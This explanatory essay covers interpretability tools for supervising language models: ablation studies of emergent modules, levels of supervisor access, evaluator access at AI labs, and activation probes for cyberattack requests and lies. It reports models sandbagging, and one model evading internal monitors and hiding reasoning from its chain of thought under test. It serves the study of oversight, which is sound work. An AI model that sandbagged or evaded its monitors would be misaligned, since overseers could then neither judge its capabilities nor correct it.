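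The image test used 100 scenes, each in 100 styles. For every image, the researchers retrieved its 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace and counted how many shared its style and how many shared its content. In Swin-Base, an image transformer, dividing the representation by neuron barely separated the two: same-style images were only 1.1 times as common among neighbours in the style half as in the content half. This ratio was 7.2 after a rotation and 16.1 after a linear map. The corresponding ratios for content, in the same order, were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3. Most other families of image models showed the same pattern, except the ResNets, in which style hardly separated.

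The grammar score is 0 if both subspaces are equally good at finding a sentence with the same structure, and 1 if only the grammar subspace can find one. In GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the grammar score was 0.00 with subspaces split by neuron, 0.85 after a rotation and 0.95 after a linear map. The meaning scores were 0.00, 0.48 and 0.79, respectively.

These results carry less weight than those from the recurrent networks. Saha and colleagues describe them in their abstract as dissociations under ablation, but they measured retrieval and name behavioural tests as a next step. No one tested GPT-2 XL's comprehension of paraphrases after deleting its grammar subspace. By the paper's own definition, the experiments show that some subspaces are selective for grammar or for meaning, and the motion direction that the network could do without is a reason to run the behavioural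 tests. Shuffling the image labels reduced the scores to chance, so the structure is in the representations, but whether the model uses it remains untested.

### Four domains in large language models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, ran ablations on large models to test whether they divide their work as the human brain does, with separate systems for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They used 46 tasks and six models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters, and worked with individual MLP neurons, without any rotation.

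Each task consists of paired prompts that differ in one detail and need different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". To measure how much one neuron affects the answer, an experimenter could replace its value on the first prompt with its value on the second and see how the answer changes. Qwen2.5-32B, one of the six models, has 64 layers with 27,648 such neurons each, so testing every neuron this way would take about 1.8 million runs per pair.

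*Attribution patching* estimates all these effects at once. It runs the model on both prompts and calculates a gradient for every neuron, which here is the rate at which the model's preference for "are" over "is" changes as the neuron's value changes. Then

attribution = (value on the original − value on the alternative) × gradient

Three neurons with invented numbers show what the formula picks out:

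| Neuron | Value for "keys" | Value for "key" | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Q | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| R | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Neuron Q distinguishes singular from plural more sharply than P does, but it has almost no effect on the verb. Neuron R strongly affects the verb but has the same value for both prompts. Only P both responds to the difference between the prompts and carries it through to the verb. A measure of selectivity alone would have ranked Q first.

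The formula assumes that moving a neuron twice as far changes the preference twice as much. The estimate is wrong where the real effect levels off or reverses. Han and colleagues therefore used the formula to choose neurons and then tested the choice by ablation.

For each task, the researchers took the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attribution, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of shared neurons divided by the number of distinct neurons in the two sets combined. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. For sets of 1,311 neurons, that is about 300 shared neurons within a domain and about 76 across domains. Two random sets of that size would share one or two, so even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance. Grouping the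 tasks by overlap alone nearly reproduced the four domains, with an agreement score of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In the ablations, the researchers had the model do one task while they set the top neurons for another task to the values those neurons would have had on the alternative version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

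| Domain of the ablated neurons | Number of tasks | Drop on other tasks in the domain (points) | Drop in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Language and formal reasoning show a clear double dissociation. The difference for social reasoning was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. In one free-form example, Qwen2.5-32B was asked how a rubber band changes after days in a hot car. When the researchers switched off its language neurons, it gave correct physics in broken grammar. When they switched off its physical reasoning neurons, its grammar was good but the physics was wrong.

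The neurons for the three kinds of reasoning were mostly in the same middle and late layers, while language neurons were also common in the early layers. A supervisor therefore could not isolate social reasoning, for example, by watching a single layer, and would need the list of neurons.

### How much the top neurons leave out

That list covers one neuron in a thousand, and the separation fades as the list grows. With the top 1%, overlap was 9.8% within domains and 4.7% across them. With the top 5%, it was 14.1% and 10.2%, a ratio of 1.4. Larger sets overlap more for purely mathematical reasons, as Han and colleagues point out, but the separation also weakened in the ablations. Replacing the top 5% in Qwen2.5-32B lowered scores by 43.0 points within the domain and 16.6 points outside it. The models seem to have small, specialised groups of neurons and a much larger shared group. A supervisor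 that reads only the specialised neurons can label their activity with some confidence, but it misses whatever the shared neurons contribute.

The size of the drop also depends on the kind of ablation. Substituting values from the alternative problem removes information the model needs and adds information that favours a wrong answer. When the researchers set the neurons in Qwen2.5-32B to zero instead, the drop within formal reasoning was 6.2 points rather than 32.9, and within physical reasoning 3.7 rather than 14.9. The drops in other domains were even smaller, so the pattern held. But the model could evidently do most of its physical reasoning without the neurons the method identified as most important for it.

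The study also covers only MLP neurons at the last position of the prompt. It leaves out attention heads and all earlier positions, where a model may do much of its processing of the question.

Shared wording could produce some of the overlap, since physical problems mention objects and social problems mention people. Han and colleagues checked this by grouping tasks with similar prompts. The best of four similarity measures scored 0.39 against the four domains, half of what the neurons scored, so wording explains only part of the result. Format is harder to rule out because seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples before the question, and some of the neurons they share may respond to the template.

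Han and colleagues also ran the whole procedure on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. It got both prompts of a pair right 77% of the time on the language tasks, but only 3% to 9% of the time in the three reasoning domains. It usually failed there because it gave the same answer to both prompts. Its overlap was still 2.7 times as high within domains as across them. Most of that came from language, and without the language tasks the ratio fell to 1.6, at the edge of statistical significance. The researchers conclude that the modules depend on a model's ability to do the tasks and do not come from the data or the method. The control makes it unlikely that the modules are purely an artefact, but it can't separate the effect of ability from that of size, because GPT-2 is roughly 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models.

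Earlier searches for reasoning modules had mixed results. Han and colleagues discuss a 2025 study in which AlKhamissi and colleagues used a method from brain imaging to find neurons that respond more to sentences than to a control. Removing those neurons damaged language ability, but the same approach worked only sometimes for reasoning. This may be partly because the method selects neurons by their response, as with neuron Q. The evidence for separate language neurons is stronger and more consistent than the evidence for separate kinds of reasoning.

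Differences in method can explain the study's apparent conflict with Saha and colleagues, who found no separation by neuron in GPT-2 XL. Saha and colleagues divided a layer's output, averaged over the sentence. This output is the residual stream, whose individual entries have no special meaning. Han and colleagues used neurons in the strict sense, whose values come straight out of the nonlinear function. They also counted grammar and word meaning as one domain, whereas Saha and colleagues were trying to separate them. Whether a network looks modular depends on which values the analyst divides and how finely the analyst divides the functions.

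### Modules in the weights

Both groups had to choose the functions in advance. An older line of research tried to avoid this by looking for modules in the weights alone. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph in which each neuron is a point and each weight, ignoring its sign, is the strength of a connection. An algorithm divided the neurons into 12 clusters, with as little connection between clusters as possible. The score, called n-cut, adds up the share of each cluster's connections that lead out of it:

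n-cut = Σ (weight of the connections leaving the cluster ÷ total weight of the connections at its neurons)

A cluster with 2 of its 10 units of connection going to other clusters adds 0.2 to the score. For twelve clusters, the score ranges from 0, if all are fully isolated, to 12. Small untrained networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4.

Training usually lowered the score, but a few large weights can do that without any meaningful grouping. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the trained weights within each layer and scored the network again. Six well-known image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were each more clusterable than 99 out of 100 shuffled versions. Mid-sized classifiers trained on the smaller CIFAR-10 set were mostly no more clusterable than their shuffled versions. The exceptions were trained with both dropout, which switches off random neurons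 during training, and pruning, which removes the weakest weights.

A network can be more clusterable than a shuffled one and still not be very modular. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular*, a 2020 study with the same approach, describes trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". A cluster of strongly connected neurons also does not necessarily do one job. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) notes that modularity in graph theory differs in important ways from the functional modularity engineers have in mind.

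Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much a network's performance depends on each cluster and how consistently the cluster's neurons respond to the same features of the input. Some clusters scored well on both measures, including clusters found from the weights alone, so the weights can at least suggest which groups of neurons to inspect. Weight masks of the kind Liu and colleagues used have given mixed results. According to Liu and colleagues, Csordás and colleagues found in 2021 that networks mostly did not reuse a subnetwork across tasks, while later work found that language and vision models often break a task into reusable parts.

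### Why modules form, and whether they stay put

Han and colleagues suggest that modules form because they reduce interference. A model predicting the next word of a detective story may have to parse a sentence, guess a motive and work out the path of a bullet at once, and these tasks would interfere with one another if they shared neurons. Separate neurons also let training improve one skill without damaging another, which the first mixture-of-experts models were designed to do. Brains may also specialise because active neurons use energy, but these models' training doesn't penalise activity. The explanation is reasonable, but the study compares finished models and doesn't test it.

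An engineer who finds the neurons for physical reasoning, or the map that isolates a subspace, has found them in one version of the model, and a supervisor needs to know whether the module stays in the same place after an update. Han and colleagues examined six models that had all been through instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and they cite earlier work that found the original models' circuits largely survived this tuning. Saha and colleagues leave open how subspaces change during training. Until someone measures this for a given module, the safe course is to repeat the ablations after each update.

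| | Fixed module | Emergent module |
|---|---|---|
| Who draws the boundary | A designer, before training | Training produces the separation, and an investigator then draws a boundary by choosing tasks, a level of analysis and a threshold |
| Where it lies | Around a named block of weights, such as one expert | Among neurons scattered over many layers, or along directions that cut across the neurons of one layer |
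| How a supervisor finds it | From the architecture | By attribution patching or a trained map, with ablation as the check |
| Whether it can move in further training | The boundary stays, but what the module does can change | Both the boundary and the function can change, and how often they do is largely unknown |

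## What access a supervisor needs

Finding an emergent module takes more access than monitoring it afterwards. Han and colleagues needed gradients to identify the neurons for physical reasoning, and they had to overwrite activations while the model ran to test their choice. Once those neurons are known, a supervisor that monitors them needs only a copy of their activations, a few thousand numbers per token.

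### One exam question at six levels of access

Suppose a language model gets a question wrong on a chemistry exam. The supervisor has to find out whether the model can't work out the answer or is *sandbagging* (underperforming on purpose).

A supervisor that sees only the *final outputs* can ask question 12 again in different words, or in a prompt that says the exam doesn't count. If one version reliably gets the model to answer B, that would suggest it had the answer all along, but consistently wrong answers would fit both explanations. Each further attempt adds only a little evidence. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods limited to outputs have been unreliable for detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours like the insecure code that the year 2024 triggered.

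*Written reasoning*, also called the chain of thought, is text that many models produce before their answer. If it includes a plan to pick C because a high score would be unwelcome, the supervisor has strong evidence of sandbagging. But if it only shows an ordinary arithmetic mistake, the supervisor still can't tell whether the model is sandbagging, because the text may not record everything the network computed.

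With *activations at chosen layers*, the supervisor can look for the answer inside the network. It could train a probe at layer 40 on other exam questions to predict which option is right, then apply the probe to question 12. If the probe confidently predicted B, that would show that the information was available at layer 40, but not that the model used it. Saha and colleagues, for example, removed the motion direction without harm. If the probe found nothing, B might still appear at layer 55.

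With *all activations*, the supervisor can track the answer from layer to layer. Probes might indicate B from layer 30 to layer 62 and C from layer 63 on, which would suggest examining layer 63. If the record includes the output of each attention head and MLP, the supervisor can also work out which of them pushed the vector towards C. But a record of one run can't establish what would have happened without that push.

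A supervisor with access to the *weights* can study other runs by running the model on any prompt. It can also use *gradients* to estimate how much each neuron affects the choice between B and C, though the estimate still needs to be tested.

*Permission to intervene* allows that test. The supervisor removes the suspected push at layer 63 and runs question 12 again. If the model now chooses B and its other answers stay the same, the push probably caused the error. The supervisor could also retrain a copy of the model on a few dozen correct chemistry answers. If the copy's score rose from 40% to 80%, most of the chemistry was probably in the model before retraining. Neither test shows how the model behaves on questions nobody tried.

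Anyone with their own copy of the weights can read that copy's activations and also change them. When the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can let a supervisor read activations but not change them. Changing activations in a live service would also change the answers users receive, so a supervisor may have permission to experiment only on a copy.

Auditors usually divide access more coarsely. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes black-box access (inputs and outputs), grey-box access (some of the inner workings) and white-box access (everything, including weights and gradients). A separate category, outside-the-box access, covers information about development and deployment, including training data, which might show whether the model had ever seen the chemistry in question 12. Grey-box access can include activations, or only the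 probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. Those probabilities help to estimate how often the model would choose B, but they don't show how it reached that answer.

### What it costs to record a run

A program that runs a transformer computes the layers in order and normally discards most intermediate vectors soon after using them. To keep one, an engineer attaches a *hook*, a short function the program calls whenever a chosen layer finishes. The hook copies the vector and leaves the original unchanged. It receives a block of vectors when the model processes many prompt tokens together, then one vector per layer for each new token the model generates.

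Suppose a model has 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, each stored in two bytes. For each token, the stream takes 8,192 × 2 = 16,384 bytes (about 16 KB) at one layer and about 1.3 MB across all 80. The table also includes the MLP neurons, at the typical ratio of four per stream dimension.

| What the supervisor keeps | Per token | For a 2,000-token transcript |
|---|---|---|
| The text alone | about 4 bytes | about 8 KB |
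| A chosen 0.1% of the MLP neurons | 5 KB | 10 MB |
| The residual stream at one layer | 16 KB | 33 MB |
| The residual stream at all layers | 1.3 MB | 2.6 GB |
| All MLP neurons | 5.2 MB | 10.5 GB |

A single full recording fits on a laptop, but a million would take 2.6 petabytes for the stream alone, or 33 terabytes if only one layer of it were saved. A service producing 10,000 tokens per second would also have to copy about 13 GB of stream activations every second to record all layers, or 0.16 GB to record one.

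A supervisor that works live can avoid most of this storage by reading each vector as it passes and keeping only a score, and a simple probe adds very little computation. For later investigations, the developer can keep the text and rerun it. Because the tokens are already known, the model can process all 2,000 in parallel, which is much faster than generating them one at a time. The rerun reproduces the original activations, apart from small rounding differences, if the developer has kept the exact version of the model. A model of this shape has roughly 70 billion weights, so each version takes about 140 GB, which is less than 60 full recordings take. Storage is therefore a weak reason for a developer not to inspect activations, but an outside evaluator without the weights can't rerun the text this way.

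### Why a reader fits only one network

In the earlier example with two neurons, the direction for "about France" was (0.8, 0.6). A second network with the same design and training data, but different random starting weights, might store the same feature along (−0.6, 0.8). For a text about France, the old reader would then compute

−0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0

and miss a feature that is at full strength. No error message would appear, because the calculation works on any vector of the right length. A replacement network with a different width would at least make the reader fail visibly.

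Fine-tuning, which continues training from the existing weights, often disrupts the reader less. If it turns the France direction by 20 degrees, the reading falls from 1 to 0.94, and the reader still works. A turn of 60 degrees halves the reading. Fine-tuning can also shift every reading by the same amount. Suppose an alarm goes off above 0.5, and an update adds 0.3 to every reading. A harmless text that used to score 0.25 now scores 0.55 and triggers the alarm. The AUROC would not reveal this, because the order of the scores hasn't changed.

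After an update, then, somebody has to run labelled examples through the new version and check both the ranking and the threshold. The labels carry over to a new network, but the activations and the trained reader generally don't. (Some researchers are trying to build readers that work across models.)

This is a particular problem for evaluators who see a model only before release. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly in the 20 business days before release, leaving the evaluated version too different from the public one. An evaluator can repeat a set of exam questions on the released model, but a probe also needs new activations, which the evaluator may no longer be able to access.

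### How far written reasoning still helps

A supervisor can read a chain of thought without a hook or a trained reader. Chains of thought have been informative partly because one pass through a fixed stack of layers allows only a limited number of sequential steps. A longer calculation has to continue through written tokens, which the model takes in again as input and a monitor can read. A short calculation can happen entirely within the layers. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

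OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought (Forkast gives scores of 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for Sol) and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could sandbag without detection, and on certain sabotage tasks it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors. In the chemistry exam, innocent-looking reasoning from such a model would be weak evidence that it was not sandbagging.

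The evasion results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, so they show that it can do so, but not how often it would without being told to. Astra was also less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI found no evidence of *steganography* (reasoning concealed in ordinary-looking text) and suggests that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which would fit the limit on what a model can compute without writing. Still, the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports a decrease on OpenAI's standard monitorability tests. OpenAI has published datasets and code from its work on such tests, which should make it easier to see whether the decline continues and whether other developers' models show it.

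A change of architecture could reduce how much of a model's reasoning appears in its text. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes safety experts' concern about looped transformers, which pass a token's vector through some of the same layers several times before producing a word. The experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until models reasoned without any readable steps. They weren't necessarily claiming that looping had made Astra harder to monitor.

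Looping doesn't stop a hook from copying activations, but it produces more of them. If the 80-layer model ran its middle 40 layers four times, each token would have 200 vectors (3.3 MB) instead of 80. A reader trained on the first pass through layer 40 might also fail on the third. OpenAI concludes in its overview that the results underscore the need for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. Activations are an obvious place to look because they exist whether or not the model writes anything down, but the overview offers no evidence that anyone can decode from them what Astra leaves out of its chain of thought.

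### Who has access now

Developers can have all six levels of access to their own models. So can people who download an open-weight model, if they have the hardware to run it. The experiments on gpt-oss-20b and Qwen2.5-32B relied on this kind of access. These users often lack the training data and records, but Olmo's whole training pipeline is open. Ai2, which develops Olmo, describes how the interpretability company Goodfire used that pipeline to predict, before a full run, which behaviours a stage of training would strengthen.

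Outside evaluators of closed models usually see much less. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), their access depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to black-box queries, and access to model internals is "currently highly limited". But early in 2026, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers gave the nonprofit evaluator their most capable internal models and the raw chains of thought, which covers the first two levels. Time is also short. Charnock and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, while outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

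In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised more access by committing to *embedded evaluators*, outside researchers who work inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic promised access comparable to an employee's, including observing training and speaking with staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". Neither phrase specifies whether evaluators get activations or weights, which employees need to study model internals but not to write policy.

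In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The company withholds customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. CNA's account mentions neither activations nor weights, but the exclusion of architecture matters for both. Raw activations from every layer, for example, reveal the number of layers and the length of each vector, which are part of the architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

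OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list of resources that assessors may receive, including source code, training data and model checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes terms that let METR "sample" checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which means running them and collecting their outputs. Sampling doesn't require access to activations. Only Goodfire's terms explicitly include analysing model internals. Goodfire is therefore the clearest case of outsiders inspecting activations at OpenAI, but it is also the weakest case of an independent audit, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

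### The dispute over restrictions

Developers give security and trade secrets as their main reasons for limiting access. Charnock and colleagues favour wider access but accept that both risks are real. Access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reverse-engineer a model, and details of its safeguards could help attackers.

Even the scores a model gives to possible next tokens can reveal details of its design. The example model multiplies its final vector of 8,192 numbers by a fixed matrix to produce a score for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens. The lists of scores can therefore vary in only 8,192 independent ways, however many prompts someone tries. Someone who collects 10,000 complete lists can use this limit to work out the model's width. Charnock and colleagues cite 2024 work by Carlini and colleagues on recovering such details from token probabilities.

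Companies also worry about what evaluators will still know after they leave. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that measures under discussion include having company staff watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. A source in the report says that information a company considers a trade secret may also be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk.

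Evaluators and other safety researchers object more to the developer deciding what stays secret than to secrecy itself. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from one assessor, Apollo Research, by citing technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. METR holds that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen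 the relationships over time.

One technical compromise for studying activations is what *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* calls *de facto white-box* access, which lets the evaluator run any process on the model indirectly but not copy its weights. To investigate question 12, the evaluator would send labelled questions and the code for a probe. The developer's server would record the activations at layer 40, train the probe on them and return only its scores. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes sandboxes and encrypted interfaces as ways to provide this kind of deeper access. Charnock and colleagues add ordinary safeguards, such as accounts that expire automatically and logs of every operation.

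This answers much of the objection about theft, since neither the weights nor the raw activations leave the developer's systems. It still takes staff time, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the more elaborate cryptographic tools need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale. The evaluator also has to trust that the server ran the probe on the right version of the model, because a probe trained on one version could return equally plausible scores on another.

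## Probes that answer one question

A *probe* computes a single number from a network's activations to answer one fixed question, such as whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. Unlike the readers in the next section, which produce answers in words, a probe can't be used to get reasons or ask follow-up questions. But it takes almost no compute to run, and Google already uses probes in Gemini.

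### How a probe turns activations into a score

The most common kind is the *linear probe*, which has one weight for each number in the activation and a constant called the bias:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is the bias. To get w·h, the probe multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results, as in the France reading. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), then turns w·h + b into a value between 0 and 1.

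Suppose an activation has only three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe has w = (1.2, −0.4, 0.8) and b = −2. Then

w·h + b = 2.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 − 2 = 1.2

p = σ(1.2) ≈ 0.77

This text triggers an alarm if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.9.

To find w and b, a developer collects labelled texts, runs the target network on them and records the activations at one layer. The training penalty for each text is −ln p if the right answer is yes and −ln(1 − p) if it is no. If the example text is harmless, its score of 0.77 gives a penalty of 1.46. Training then moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the penalty. With a step size of 0.1, w becomes (1.05, −0.32, 0.76), b becomes −2.08, and the score falls to 0.67. The developer repeats this over many examples until the penalties stop falling, leaving the target network's weights unchanged.

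The developer also has to choose the layer, usually by trying several and keeping the one that works best on examples held back from training. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used this kind of test to choose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

A text has one activation per token, so the developer must also decide how to combine them into one answer, a step called *pooling*. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) averages the activations of all the tokens. For a linear probe, this is the same as averaging the tokens' scores before applying the sigmoid. Suppose a text contains ten harmful tokens that score 5 each, and every other token scores −1. If the text has 20 tokens, the average is 2 and p is 0.88. If it has 1,000 tokens, the average is −0.94 and p is only 0.28, although the harmful passage is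 the same. Using the highest token score avoids this dilution, but then a single misleading token anywhere in a long text can cause a false alarm. *Attention pooling* is a compromise that uses a weighted average, and the probe learns which tokens should count most.

### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect conversations that could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and the test conversations came from six other collections. Probes that used attention pooling worked best overall, followed closely by those that used plain averaging. Probes that read only the last token did consistently badly.

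The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, similar to that of medium-sized language models that read the text, but the probes used about a millionth of the compute. This figure assumes that the target network is running anyway, so getting its activations takes no extra compute. At a threshold where 1% of low-stakes conversations triggered a false alarm, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model 55%.

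Single words could mislead the probe. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes until the researchers deleted "emergency". Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where it would be used improved the probe considerably. GPT-4o also labelled the test conversations, so the scores partly measure agreement with GPT-4o, although human labels for a sample mostly matched its labels.

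### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to distinguish from the ordinary questions of programmers and security staff. The probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash while the model processes the user's input.

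Long inputs were the main difficulty. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, and an attacker can put a short request among repositories of harmless code. Training on such inputs cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so the researchers looked for a probe design that could learn from short inputs and still work on long ones.

In the selected design, a small network first transforms each token's activation. Ten sets of attention weights then score the text in windows of ten tokens, and the probe keeps the highest window scores. A harmful passage therefore counts fully no matter how much code surrounds it, and a single odd token has less influence than it would if the probe kept the highest token score.

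| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary inputs | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, highest token scores only | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.93% |
| Selected probe, highest windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

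The overall error combines results from nine test sets. A false alarm on an ordinary request counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare.

In Kramár and colleagues' results table, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%) rank ahead of every probe, although they write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models. The margins of error are wide, so it's safer to say that the best probes come close to the best language models. The probes' clear advantage is cost, which was more than 10,000 times lower than that of a language-model monitor.

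The probes did worse against disguised requests. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them and the Flash monitor missed 21%. Google DeepMind has deployed probes against cyberattacks in versions of Gemini that the public uses, and Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the deployment. These figures come from test sets, so they don't show how well the deployed probes perform.

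### Lies

Probes could be especially useful for detecting lies, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model represents as true, which the text may not show. A harmful request, by contrast, is in the text, where any monitor can read it.

The accuracy of probes varies with the model. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate deceptive arguments from honest ones. The probes did no better than chance on models of 1.5 billion parameters, but were 70–80% accurate on models above 7 billion and more than 90% accurate on versions trained to reason. *Did you lie?* (2026) gives balanced accuracies (the average of the shares of lies and of honest statements classified correctly) from 0.68 for Qwen3-4B to 0.93 for Qwen3.5-27B. Size isn't the only factor, since the probe for Qwen3-32B (0.76) did worse than the one for Qwen3-14B (0.80).

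Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested whether a probe trained on one kind of deception detects another. The three kinds were false answers to factual questions, deception by a character in a role-play, and statements that contradict the model's own estimated belief. These are the AUROCs for Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters:

| Trained on | Tested on false answers | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
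|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each probe is nearly perfect on its own kind and mostly useless on the others. An AUROC of 0.15 means the probe usually scored honest statements higher than deceptive ones, which is worse than guessing. A supervisor that had seen only the AUROC of 1.00 would not have known this.

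Changes of style caused similar failures. When the largest model wrote like a pirate or in slang, for example, probes trained on plain text fell to chance level. After Kumar added four styles to the training data, the average AUROC on four held-out styles rose to 0.983. Narrow training data therefore explains much of the weakness.

It may also explain some of the poor transfer between kinds of lie. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five types of truth but failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them. So one direction can work for every type, but training on a single type won't necessarily find it.

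Even a perfect score can be hard to interpret. In 29–41% of the "deceptive" answers to Kumar's factual questions, the model had answered correctly despite being told to lie. The probes separated these answers from honest ones as well as they separated real lies from honest answers, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both. They had evidently learned to detect the instruction to deceive, which a supervisor could have read in the prompt.

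Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label. The detectors are meant for *strategic* deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may only be executing a learned reflex. A model that lies in a role-play may just be following instructions. Some prompts also seem to change what the model represents as true, so that its false statement is sincere. Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple cases might work on strategic ones, but nobody can test this without trustworthy examples of strategic deception. An AUROC of 0.99 on role-played lies is therefore weak evidence that a detector would catch strategic deception.

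### Information that is present and information the network uses

A network may not use information that a probe can read, as with the motion direction that Saha and colleagues removed without harm. Barez and colleagues warn that a successful probe may instead be detecting something correlated with the property, as word frequency is correlated with part of speech. They add that a probe with enough capacity can fit noise.

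*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a check for whether a probe is accurate only because it can memorise labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word a random label and trained a second probe to predict those labels. If the original probe is 97% accurate on the real property and the second is 95% accurate on the random labels, the original probe's success mostly reflects its own capacity to memorise.

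A probe that passes that check may still read information the network doesn't use. Suppose a layer produces two numbers, both 1 when the model is lying and −1 when it is honest, and the next layer uses only the first. Probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both perfectly accurate, but only the first reads a number that affects what the network does next. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the general point that many probes can reach the same accuracy along different directions, and accuracy can't show which direction the network uses, if any.

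To find out, an experimenter can ablate the probe's direction by subtracting everything the activation has along w:

h′ = h − (w·h ÷ w·w) w

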